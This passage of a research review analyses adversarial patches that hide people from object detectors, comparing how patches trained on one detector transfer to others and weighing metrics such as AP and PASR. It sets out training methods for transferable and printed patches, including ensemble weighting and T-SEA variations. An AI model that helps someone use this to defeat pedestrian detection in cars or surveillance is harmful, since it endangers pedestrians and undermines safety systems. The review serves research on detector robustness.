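| Trained on R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Trained on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
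| Trained on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |

In the YOLOv3 column, AP is 81.6 without a patch and 65.6 with a grey one, so covering part of the body lowers AP by 16.0 points. The patch trained on YOLOv2 brings AP down to 18.1, 47.5 points below the grey patch and almost as low as the 17.8 for the patch trained on YOLOv3 itself. The patch trained on R50-C4 brings AP down to 57.6, only 8.0 points below the grey patch.

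Wu and colleagues report that their adversarial patches lowered the average precision (AP) of every detector by at least 29%. The smallest drop was on YOLOv3, where the patch trained on R50-C4 lowered AP from 81.6 to 57.6. Two thirds of that loss occurred simply because the patch covered part of the object.

The size of such a small effect also depends on the control. YOLOv3's AP was 62.6 with the Seurat detail, which Wu and colleagues chose because it looks like their YOLOv2 patch, and 70.0 with random colours. The pattern of the R50-C4 patch therefore lowers AP by 5.0 points relative to the Seurat detail and 12.4 relative to random colours. For the YOLOv2 patch the drops are 44.5 and 51.9 points, so its success doesn't depend on which control is used.

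AP does not measure how many people a patch hid, but it sets a rough upper limit. Precision is never above 1, so AP can't exceed the detector's highest recall. With the R50-C4 patch, YOLOv3 must still have put a correct box on at least 58% of the people, though perhaps with low confidence, so the patch hid at most 42% of them at the detector's lowest threshold. With the YOLOv2 patch the limit is 82%, which is consistent with the middle claim (that one pattern can hide most people from most unseen detectors) but does not establish it.

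### Lopsided transfer

The patch trained on YOLOv3 lowered R50-C4's AP from 45.9 with a grey patch to 28.3, a loss of 17.6 points. The patch trained on R50-C4 lowered YOLOv3's AP by 8.0 points. The imbalance was even clearer with the patch trained on YOLOv2, which lowered R50-C4's AP to 21.1, compared with 24.5 for the patch trained on R50-C4 itself.

The R50-C4 patch was fairly weak even against its own source detector, which partly explains its poor transfer to YOLO. The patch from the other version of Faster R-CNN, R50-FPN, transferred much better, lowering YOLOv3's score to 40.2, compared with 57.6 for the R50-C4 patch. Wu and colleagues trained the Faster R-CNN patches on images 250 pixels on the shorter side and tested them at 800 pixels, whereas the YOLO images were 640 pixels square throughout. They found that the smaller training images gave stronger attacks, but the difference in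 image size still makes it harder to attribute the imbalance to the detectors' designs.

The good results of YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN seem to conflict with *AdvSerial*, in which patches trained on YOLO versions hid at most 30% of people from Faster R-CNN. The two studies used different patches and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the gap may be explained by the patch covering part of the person, because a grey rectangle alone lowered R50-C4's score from 78.7 to 45.9.

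Wu and colleagues also retrained each detector from scratch, keeping its design but giving it new weights. The YOLOv2 patch worked even better on the retrained YOLOv2, with an AP of 7.5. The YOLOv3 patch was much less effective on the retrained YOLOv3, which had an AP of 36.1, about twice that of the original. The pattern still had a clear effect, since the retrained YOLOv3 scored 57.5 with a grey patch. But the YOLOv2 patch lowered its AP further, to 25.7, so evidently a patch doesn't always transfer best to a detector of the design it was trained on.

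Patches that don't touch the person can lose far more of their effect on a different detector. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (2022), Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues put patches in a corner of the image and measured detection only for people who did not overlap them. The strongest patch lowered YOLOv2's AP for people from 76.13 to 59.47. On a YOLOv2 with different weights, AP was 75.55, so almost none of the effect remained.

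Wu and colleagues tried to improve transfer by training patches on ensembles of detectors. On R50-C4, which was not used in training, a patch trained on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN worked slightly better than patches trained on either of those detectors alone. On YOLOv3, also not used in training, it worked much worse than the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone, leaving an AP of 39.0 rather than 18.1. Even a patch trained on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained R50-FPN lowered YOLOv3's AP only to 29.8.

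Continuing to train the finished YOLOv2 patch on R50-FPN didn't help either. YOLOv3's AP rose to 31.6, and R50-FPN's rose from 21.5 to 24.2, even though the extra training targeted R50-FPN. At least with this training method, adding a source detector could weaken a patch that already transferred well.

The patches also lowered AP on six other detectors with different networks or designs, including RetinaNet and FCOS, a detector without preset boxes. Patches trained on COCO worked on people in two other photograph collections, Pascal VOC and Inria, and on detectors trained on VOC, which were easier to fool than those trained on COCO. Testing on VOC-trained detectors matters because the detectors in most transfer tables share their training photographs, whereas a camera's owner may have trained the detector on different ones.

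### A person patch on chairs and televisions

The patch trained to hide people also affects other objects. Wu and colleagues pasted it onto objects from all 20 Pascal VOC classes and compared it with a grey patch and with patches trained on horses and buses. The table shows the AP for seven of the classes.

| Object | No patch | Grey | Person patch | Horse patch | Bus patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
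| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 20.8 |
| Bus | 82.9 | 26.9 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Chair | 57.2 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Bird | 76.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Potted plant | 48.0 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Television | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 | 35.3 | 29.5 |

The person patch almost eliminated correct detections of chairs, birds and plants, but most of that loss also occurred with the plain grey patch. For birds, the grey patch lowered AP by 69.9 points and the person patch by 75.3. Televisions give better evidence that the pattern itself has an effect, beyond covering the object. The grey patch lowered their AP by only 13.6 points, perhaps because a television with a grey rectangle on it still looks like a television, and the person patch lowered it by another 49.4.

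The person patch hid objects better than plain grey in all 20 classes, so its effect is not specific to people. It hid horses better than the horse patch did, and buses better than the bus patch did. The horse patch was worse than plain grey at hiding horses and beat grey in only half of the classes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch works on so many classes because people appear in photographs with most other things. The table doesn't test that explanation, and given how weak the horse patch was, it is also possible that the training simply produced a better patch for people than for horses.

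The class table shows that the pattern suppresses televisions as well as people, so its effect doesn't depend on specifically human features. This makes it more plausible that the pattern would also affect a detector that represents people differently. But the table covers only one detector, so it doesn't show that the pattern works on others.

### Twenty-eight real-time detectors

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, tested patches on newer versions of YOLO than Wu and colleagues had. They trained 280 patches, ten on each of 28 detectors, and tested every patch on all 28, using photographs of people from the Inria and COCO datasets. The detectors were YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO-NAS in several sizes, plus RT-DETR, the only family outside YOLO.

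All the patches were made with nearly the same method, based on that of Thys and colleagues. Training lowered the highest objectness score for YOLOv7, which still produces such a score, and the highest class score for most of the other detectors. For YOLOv10, it lowered the sum of the highest scores from both sets of outputs. In the tests, each patch was a square at the centre of the person's box, with sides three quarters as long as the box's shorter side. In a box 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, the patch would be 37.5 pixels wide and cover about 19% of the box.

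Patches from larger networks usually transferred better than those from smaller networks of the same family. The strongest patches, from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks, had a considerable effect on quite different detectors. Patches from RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 networks transferred poorly on both sets of photographs. Bayer and colleagues present most of these results as shaded grids, so it is easier to see which networks produced strong or weak patches than how large the differences were.

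The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks were also the most resistant to patches from other families. Patches trained on a small, older detector therefore work less well against a large, recent one than patches trained the other way round. This asymmetry resembles the one in the table by Wu and colleagues, but here it also occurs between different sizes of the same design.

Bayer and colleagues checked whether the weak patches looked different from the rest. Their average colour was almost the same. On a scale from 0 to 255, the patches from a small YOLOv8 averaged 100 for red, 103 for green and 103 for blue, against 97, 99 and 97 for all 280 patches. The researchers then ran every patch through an image classifier and grouped the patches on a map by the features it extracted. Patches from the same source tended to cluster together, and the weak ones from RT-DETR and a small YOLOv8 lay far from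 the centre. The differences in strength therefore seem to lie more in shapes and textures than in overall colour.

The grey control squares unexpectedly lowered accuracy by different amounts depending on their shade, and all 28 networks were sensitive to the shade exactly halfway between black and white. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training. Programs commonly use this grey to fill the margins around a photograph and the gaps in "mosaic" training images, which combine several photographs, so a network may learn to associate it with the absence of objects. Bayer and colleagues did not test this explanation. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced their white control with other colours, but they tested this only on YOLOv3 and with patches that didn't have to lie on an object.

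A mid-grey square may interfere with detection in ways beyond covering the body. If so, subtracting its effect makes an adversarial pattern look weaker than it is. The figures from Wu and colleagues fit this, since random colours reduced detection less than grey did on all their detectors. It is therefore safer to use several control patches than one.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested smaller patches on newer detectors. Each patch was half as wide as the shorter side of a person's box, and about half of the people in the COCO photographs had one. Grey squares of that size lowered the AP of a medium-sized YOLOv10 from 0.59 to 0.52, averaged over 11 shades. (This AP is averaged over several IoU thresholds, so it is lower than Wu and colleagues' figures even without a patch.) The researchers then retrained the detector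 to withstand patches, trained new patches on the hardened version and repeated the cycle. Patches from later rounds generalised better to other YOLO detectors than those from the first.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patches made of flat-coloured cells, optimised within fixed colour palettes, on a range of YOLO detectors. Compared with reference patterns, the patches lowered AP by about 37% on average. AP fell least on YOLOv9e, a large network (18%), and next least on YOLOv12n, the smallest of its series (27%), so size isn't the only thing that makes a detector resistant.

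These patches were all optimised against detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* instead tested patches made for image classifiers, which had little effect on recent YOLO versions. Mean AP fell by 3.3 points on YOLOv8, 4.4 on YOLOv9 and 3.0 on YOLOv10. The comparison has no control patch, so even these small losses may come partly from the patches covering part of the image.

There is good evidence that digital patches transfer within the YOLO family, so the weak claim, that one pattern can lower the scores of several unseen detectors, holds within that family. A 37% relative fall in AP doesn't settle the middle claim, because the detector may still find most people.

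### Transformer and open-vocabulary detectors

Some recent studies conclude that attacks transfer badly to transformers, but most of the evidence comes from attacks that slightly change every pixel of the photograph. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, excluded patches because a faint change to the whole image and a conspicuous square can't be compared on one scale of visibility. They also tested no attack designed purely to make objects vanish, because no recent one had published code. Their benchmark is therefore indirect evidence about patches that hide people.

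The strongest attack in it, OSFD, weakens the features a detector relies on most and amplifies those next to them. It isn't universal either, because it computes a new alteration for each photograph, which took 44 seconds on average. The table shows the percentage by which OSFD lowered mean AP on three detectors that weren't used to compute the alterations, alongside results for a second attack, EBAD, which tries to make the detector mislabel objects.

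| Victim detector | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | EBAD from YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 53.9 |
| YOLOX | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 |
| DINO | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

DINO, a more recent detector of the DETR type, kept most of its accuracy, but the original DETR, also a transformer detector, lost about 90%. Under EBAD, DETR did far worse than YOLOX, a convolutional detector. The significant gap that Winter and colleagues describe in transfer from convolutional networks to transformers therefore does not extend to every transformer detector. DETR in this test started from a ResNet-50, the same convolutional network that Faster R-CNN used, while DINO used a large transformer, Swin-L. DINO was also the most accurate of the detectors on unaltered photographs. Any of these differences could explain its resistance.

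The Mask R-CNN column supports the idea that similarity matters. In this benchmark, Mask R-CNN started from a smaller version of the Swin transformer, and attacks computed on it hurt DINO more than attacks from either convolutional source did.

The benchmark included one universal attack, Phantom Sponges, which adds the same alteration to every photograph. It lowered DETR's mean AP by 18.4% and DINO's by 2.3%. The attack is designed to create false detections while preserving the real ones, so these small losses don't rule out a universal alteration that hides objects.

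Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, extended such tests to GLIP and Grounding DINO. These open-vocabulary detectors are trained on images and text, and look for whatever a user describes in words rather than a fixed list of classes. The researchers computed EBAD alterations using four older detectors as sources (YOLOv3, SSD, Faster R-CNN and FCOS) and compared them with random noise of the same maximum strength.

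The alterations lowered DETR's accuracy by 25.5%, slightly more than the 23.3% for a Faster R-CNN with a larger network than the source Faster R-CNN. Large versions of GLIP and Grounding DINO lost only 6.3% and 6.1%. Random noise alone lowered that Grounding DINO's accuracy by 2.5%, so the attack added little. RTMDet, a recent family of convolutional detectors, lost between 9.8% and 12.3%, about as much as a smaller GLIP. Nguyen and colleagues mention new architectures, training methods and larger training sets as possible reasons why newer detectors are more resistant, but their experiment doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

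Fewer studies have tested actual patches on transformers. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) reports that patches transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which apply a transformer to small square tiles of an image. Success rates on four vision transformers ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%. However, these were classifiers rather than detectors, and only decided whether a picture showed a person.

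The experiment is also weak evidence of transfer. The training method came from work on convolutional detectors, but its loss was the transformer's own "person" probability, and the results list a separate number of training steps for each target. Apparently the method was reused, but a new patch was trained for each network. The only clear case of transfer is one photograph, in which a patch made for one of the transformers lowered another's confidence from 99.35% to 30.28%. The patches were large, set at 30% to 60% of the image, and there was no control patch. Cools and colleagues discuss CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, but did not test it.

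Results for DETR-type detectors are mixed. In the 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues, RT-DETR networks resisted patches trained on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better than those trained on other YOLO versions, and patches trained on RT-DETR transferred poorly. But in *AdvSerial*, a patch trained on Deformable DETR worked well against YOLO versions, so DETR-type detectors are not always bad sources of patches. *AdvSerial* spread its pattern across simulated clothing and used a more elaborate training method, while Bayer and colleagues trained a simple square with much the same settings for every detector. RT-DETR may need different settings to produce a good patch.

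GLIP and Grounding DINO faced only faint, whole-image alterations in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, which leaves open how well they resist patches.

### Failed transfer and robustness

A patch may fail on a victim detector because that detector resists patches in general, because the patch is poor, or because the source and victim have different weaknesses. Training another patch on the victim itself helps to distinguish these cases. In one table from Wu and colleagues, YOLOv3 kept an AP of 57.6 under the patch trained on R50-C4 but only 17.8 under the patch trained on YOLOv3, so the higher figure doesn't show that YOLOv3 resists patches in general.

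Nguyen and colleagues found the same contrast with EBAD on seven detectors, each of which served as both source and victim. A small version of YOLOv3 lost 43.4% of its mean AP to alterations computed with its own weights, the largest white-box loss of the seven. Alterations computed with the other six detectors reduced its mean AP by only 4.4% on average, the smallest transfer loss of the seven.

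An attack can fail to transfer even between two detectors of the same design. Winter and colleagues tested TOG, an older whole-image attack, on the YOLOv3 implementation it was made for and on another implementation with different weights. The version meant to make objects vanish lowered mean AP from 78.7 to 17.2 on the first, but only from 75.8 to 66.9 on the second. This smaller drop does not show that the second YOLOv3 is a robust detector.

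A weak white-box result does not prove that a detector is robust. Bayer and colleagues found that patches trained on almost every other detector family worked better against YOLO-NAS than patches trained on YOLO-NAS itself, and much the same was true of RT-DETR. An attacker with full access to a detector should do at least as well as one without, because he could always use the other families' patches. Training on these two detectors must therefore have missed more effective patterns.

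DETR is a similar case. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, EBAD lowered DETR's mean AP by 8.0% when it used DETR's own weights and by an average of 7.9% when it used those of other detectors, so knowing the weights made almost no difference. But DETR was vulnerable to a better-targeted attack. Winter and colleagues report that AFOG, which was designed for transformers, lowered DETR's score from 80.3 on unaltered photographs to 13.2, though it allowed changes three times as large as those in the EBAD test. Resizing the altered photographs to their original dimensions, an ordinary step of image processing, removed most of the effect and brought the score back up to 66.6. The attack would be even less likely to survive a change of detector.

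An attacker with access to a detector's scores can also find a weakness without transferring a patch from another detector, as in the attack on YOLOS in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*.

Some failures may be due more to the patch's position than to the detector. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch at one fixed place in the image, and it had a 95% success rate on YOLOv3. Moving the patch slightly, even by a single pixel, cut success on the same detector to around 18%. Patches trained at random positions reached 73.5%. Another detector often has a different input size and grid, so a patch trained with too little variation could fail on it for the same reason.

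These distinctions matter little in practice to someone who must choose a pattern without knowing the detector, because a patch that fails to transfer doesn't hide anyone. They do matter for the strong claim that one pattern can defeat any detector. A failed transfer refutes that claim only for the pattern tested, whereas a robust detector would refute it for all patterns. DINO looks like the best candidate for such a detector in the whole-image tests, but Winter and colleagues tested patterns on it without training any on it. They note that this may explain part of its apparent robustness.

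## Patches trained to work on unseen detectors

In most of these tests, transfer was a by-product of training on one detector. Several groups have since tried to train for it directly by reducing overfitting. A network trained on too few photographs learns their peculiarities and does badly on new ones. Similarly, a patch trained on one detector can exploit a weakness specific to that detector's weights and do badly on others. Using more photographs doesn't prevent this, because they all pass through the same network.

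The obvious remedy is ensemble training. With K source detectors, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k L_k$$

where L_k is the loss on detector k and α_k is its weight, which is the same for all detectors in the simplest version. A weakness peculiar to one detector lowers only one term of the sum, whereas a shared weakness lowers all of them. The optimisation should therefore favour shared weaknesses, which an unseen detector is more likely to have too. In practice, the ensemble patches of Wu and colleagues often transferred worse than their best single-detector patch. The search method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* avoids the problem by querying the victim, but it fits a new patch to each image and so doesn't produce a common pattern.

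### One detector in many variants

Suitable detectors are hard to collect, and training against all of them multiplies the computation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, tried to imitate an ensemble with a single detector by varying three things at random during training:

- **Photographs.** The program crops, flips, recolours and slightly rotates them.
- **Network.** Many detectors contain blocks of layers that add a correction to the features passing through them. Half of the time the program leaves a block alone. Otherwise it multiplies the correction by a random number between 0 and 2, so the patch faces a slightly different detector at each step.
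- **Patch.** Nine times out of ten, the program hides a random part of the patch under a grey square, so that the effect can't depend on one small area.

They also changed two ordinary training settings, making the patch a little smaller relative to the person and reducing the optimisation step size more gradually.

Huang and colleagues trained patches on each of eight detectors in turn and tested them on the other seven, using 614 Inria photographs for training and 288 for testing. They treated each detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as correct, so average precision (AP) is 100 without a patch. The table gives the AP with a patch, averaged over the unseen detectors in each group.

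| Source detector | Unseen YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | SSD | All unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.4 | 16.4 | 20.6 | 9.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 46.2 | 49.1 | 55.4 | 47.9 |
| YOLOv4 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 29.4 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 40.2 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 30.8 | 19.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.3 | (source) | 26.5 | 10.9 |
| SSD | 17.7 | 28.5 | (source) | 19.3 |
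| Grey control patch | 76.4 | 61.8 | 72.1 | 74.1 |

For each patch trained on a YOLO detector, five of the seven victims are also YOLO versions, so the last column mostly measures transfer within that family. The patch trained on Faster R-CNN is better evidence of transfer between families. It lowered AP to between 4.0 and 13.6 on the six YOLO detectors, none of which has Faster R-CNN's two-stage design.

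The choice of source detector mattered a great deal. With the same training method, the YOLOv3 patch left an average AP of 40.3, more than four times as much as the YOLOv2 patch. An attacker who doesn't know the victim detector can't easily tell in advance which source will work best, so the average over all sources is a fairer guide than the result for the best source.

Much of the improvement came from ordinary training settings. With YOLOv2 as the source, the older method of Thys and colleagues left an average AP of 36.5 on the unseen detectors. Changing two settings lowered this to 16.6, and adding the three kinds of variation lowered it to 9.2. About 20 of the 27 points therefore came from the settings rather than from imitating an ensemble, so the older patch could evidently have been more effective.

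The variation had clearer effects with YOLOv5 as the source. Each on its own, varying the photographs lowered the average AP from 48.3 to 42.4, varying the network lowered it to 39.4, and hiding parts of the patch lowered it to 32.5. All three together lowered it to 19.6. The same patch left an average AP of 19.9 on unseen detectors in surveillance footage, but 38.9 on the more varied photographs of people in COCO. Huang and colleagues give no control results for those two collections. None of their detectors is a transformer, and their way of varying the network can't be applied directly to one.

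### Balancing several source detectors

A plain ensemble can fail because some detectors are harder to attack than others. The optimisation may make quick progress on the easy ones and neglect the rest. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, therefore recompute the weights throughout training. For each source detector k they use two ratios. The ratio g_k is the current loss divided by the detector's average score on unaltered photographs, so it is high while the detector still finds most people. The ratio l_k is the current loss divided by a running average of earlier losses, and it exceeds 1 when the attack on that detector is losing ground. The weight is

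$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(g_k\, l_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(g_j\, l_j/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how much the weights can differ. Suppose the attack has reduced the scores of three detectors to 10%, 20% and 60% of their original values, and the losses have been steady, so that every l_k is 1. With τ = 1 the weights are 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44. The most resistant detector then has the most influence on the next change to the patch.

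Yan and colleagues trained their patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN using the Inria photographs. The table compares its AP with that of a grey patch, a patch trained on Faster R-CNN alone, and one trained on a plain ensemble of the same three detectors.

| Detector | Role in the ensembles | Grey | Faster R-CNN alone | Plain ensemble | Rebalanced ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Source | 72.66 | 7.55 | 12.27 | 5.90 |
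| YOLOv3 | Source | 74.17 | 7.09 | 14.98 | 1.86 |
| Faster R-CNN | Source | 61.54 | 18.47 | 41.35 | 15.38 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | Unseen | 67.52 | 10.27 | 43.70 | 3.01 |
| YOLOv4 | Unseen | 66.52 | 10.89 | 16.49 | 3.94 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | Unseen | 60.93 | 10.18 | 27.10 | 6.81 |
| DETR | Unseen | 52.86 | 18.19 | 38.89 | 8.89 |

Three of the four unseen detectors are closely related to two source detectors, so DETR is the only test on a new family. The rebalanced patch lowered DETR's AP to 8.89, compared with 46.52 for a white control patch, which affected DETR more than the grey one did. The difference of almost 38 points is large, but DETR is only one transformer detector and a fairly old one.

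The plain ensemble is a weak baseline, because the patch trained on Faster R-CNN alone beat it on all seven detectors. Rebalancing lowered DETR's AP by 30 points relative to the plain ensemble, but by only 9 relative to the Faster R-CNN patch.

The reason the rebalancing works is less clear. When Yan and colleagues used only g_k, the AP of YOLOv3-tiny was 34.99, and with only l_k it was 41.58, hardly better than the plain ensemble. With both, it fell to 3.01. They give one result for each version, so some of this drop could come from differences between training runs. They also tested AdaEA, an older method that gives a source detector more weight if attacks computed on it work well on the others. It lowered AP to 5.57, 4.09 and 5.28 on the three unseen YOLO detectors, about as low as the new method did. The benefit may therefore come from adjusting the weights at all rather than from this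 particular formula.

Yan and colleagues printed patches 45 cm square, fixed them to T-shirts and filmed the wearers indoors and outdoors. In 355 frames, AP ranged from 16.78 on Faster R-CNN to 35.10 on YOLOv4-tiny, compared with 33.56 to 49.62 for the plain ensemble. They give no figures for a printed control patch and did not include DETR in this test.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, a method for driving scenes. At each step, AdvAD subtracts from each detector's weight an amount proportional to that detector's loss, to stop detectors with large losses from dominating, whereas Yan and colleagues raise the weights of those detectors. The adjustment made almost no difference in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where removing it raised the unseen detector's AP from 32.08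 to 32.18.

SSD is the only unseen detector in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison. They trained the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN with Inria photographs and tested it on COCO and Pascal VOC, averaging AP over all object classes, not just people. On COCO, SSD's AP was 32.08 with the patch, 52.07 with a white control and 56.89 with a grey one. On VOC, the figures were 26.31, 43.84 and 49.30. When they swapped the detectors' roles on COCO, AP with the patch was 28.15 for YOLOv5 as the unseen detector and 33.87 for Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN figure was only 11.7 points below that detector's white control.

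All three results show transfer beyond the effect of covering the object, but they are far from the single-digit figures that Yan and colleagues report. The different test images and classes may explain part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also retested older patches trained on YOLOv5. For SSD on COCO, AP was 40.06 with the T-SEA patch and 37.47 with the patch of Thys and colleagues, so T-SEA no longer had the advantage that Huang and colleagues had measured.

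The evidence from driving scenes consists of example pictures. Some show trucks to which Zhu and colleagues added patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, and others show printed patches. The researchers note that in the simulator the patch displaced bounding boxes and produced false detections, which lowered AP further. Neither effect means that the detector missed the object.

### Attacking the boxes as well as the scores

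TriPatch, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, displaces boxes on purpose. The paper argues that the parts of a detector can compensate for one another, because boxes may stay accurate when a patch only lowers their scores. TriPatch therefore combines three losses. The first is the average confidence of the person boxes. The second is the overlap between these boxes and the person's true box, weighted by confidence. The third concerns non-maximum suppression (NMS), and averages the following quantity over pairs of the most confident boxes:

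$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,\mathrm{IoU}_{ij}-0.5}\right) c_i\, c_j$$

Here IoU_ij is the overlap of boxes i and j, c_i and c_j are their confidences, and 0.5 is a typical overlap limit for NMS.

The patch can reduce this quantity by lowering the confidences, which helps hide the person, but it can also do so by pushing the boxes apart. Two boxes with confidences of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 contribute 0.69, and NMS would delete one of them. If their IoU falls to 0.2, they contribute only 0.45, which improves the loss, but NMS now keeps both boxes.

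The paper tests TriPatch on Inria and COCO photographs with seven YOLO versions, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9, and Faster R-CNN. It again treats the boxes on unaltered photographs as correct. When patches trained on one YOLO version were tested on another, AP on Inria fell to between 0.08 and 37.16. The transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN is uncertain because the text describes the columns of the results table as victims, but the table labels the rows that way. Patches trained on YOLO versions left Faster R-CNN with an AP between 32.21 and 44.25 if the text is right, or between 1.15 and 36.86 if the labels are right. The table has no control patches, and the comparison with earlier methods uses only results on the source detectors, so it can't be used to judge whether TriPatch transfers better than they do.

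The printed test used a patch 24 cm square, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. The researchers ran 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. They report the highest success at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera. The paper doesn't name the detector used in these trials or describe a printed control, so the results are not evidence of transfer. The distances are also short for a surveillance camera.

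### What a low AP can hide

The use of AP to judge attacks had drawn criticism well before these papers. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) pointed out that a face detector may find false faces on the patch. These false detections lower precision, and therefore AP, even if the detector still finds the real face. The paper proposed measuring recall at a threshold high enough to keep precision above 0.99. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reported missed objects, false detections and wrong labels separately. But it counted an object as missed if no confident box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with it, so an object whose box had only shrunk could count as missed.

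Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. Their main criticism is that AP can be close to zero even when every person still has a box, which they show in photographs with T-SEA patches. In some, the detector has replaced one good box with several fragments, such as one around the head and another around the legs. In others, a single box has shrunk until its IoU with the true box is below 0.5. Attack success rate (ASR) has the same weakness because it also requires an IoU of 0.5 for a valid detection. Cao and colleagues argue that such cases should not count as successful attacks, because a car would still brake for a person whose upper body has a box.

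They propose the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR). A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

$$\mathrm{PASR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

T is the number of images in which the detector found at least one person before the attack. H_t is 1 if image t contains a hidden person after the attack and 0 otherwise.

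Suppose an image shows three people, each 50 by 150 pixels, and the detector finds them all before they put on patches. Afterwards, the person on the left still has a correct box. The person in the middle has a 50 by 50 box around the head and shoulders (IoU 0.33) and a 50 by 70 box around the legs (IoU 0.47). The person on the right has no box. Two of the three people lack a valid detection, so ASR is 67%. Only one of the three predicted boxes is correct, so AP is 0.33 if that box has the highest confidence and 0.11 if it has the lowest. PASR is 100%, because one person is hidden. The table adds three other outcomes for the same image.

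| Boxes on the three people | AP | ASR | PASR | People with no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, one in fragments, one missing | 0.11 to 0.33 | 67% | 100% | 1 |
| All three in fragments | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Two correct, one missing | 0.67 | 33% | 100% | 1 |
| All three missing | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3 |

AP and ASR each give the same score to the second and last outcomes, although the patch hides nobody in the second and everybody in the last. PASR gives those two different scores, but it gives the third outcome, in which the patch hides one person, the same score as the last.

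PASR therefore applies a strict test to each person but a lenient one to each image, which counts as a success if even one person is hidden. If a patch has an independent 20% chance of hiding each person, it succeeds on 20% of images with one person but 67% of images with five (1 − 0.8⁵). Cao and colleagues defend this rule for cars because missing a single pedestrian can be fatal. It suits surveillance less well, because a person who wants to avoid a camera gains nothing when the detector misses somebody else. In a crowd, PASR can also understate a patch's success, because a hidden person counts as detected if a neighbour's box touches them.

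PASR still gives a useful upper limit on the share of people whom no box overlaps, averaged image by image. That share is zero in an image that doesn't count as a success and at most 100% in one that does, so the average can't exceed PASR.

### Transfer under the stricter count

Cao and colleagues retested earlier patches on eight collections of photographs, seven of them from driving. The next table shows PASR for patches trained on YOLOv2, with random patterns as a control. The last column is their own patch. It keeps T-SEA's three kinds of variation but lowers the product of objectness, class score and IoU with the largest person's box. (They also adapted the training to high-resolution images, in which people are relatively small.)

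| Unseen detector | Random pattern | Thys and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | T-SEA | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 26.8% | 32.2% | 36.2% | 50.2% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.8% | 31.1% | 39.8% | 51.0% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 19.5% | 20.4% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.1% | 26.2% | 27.3% | 44.1% | 50.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 25.2% | 26.5% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
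| SSD | 18.2% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49.5% |

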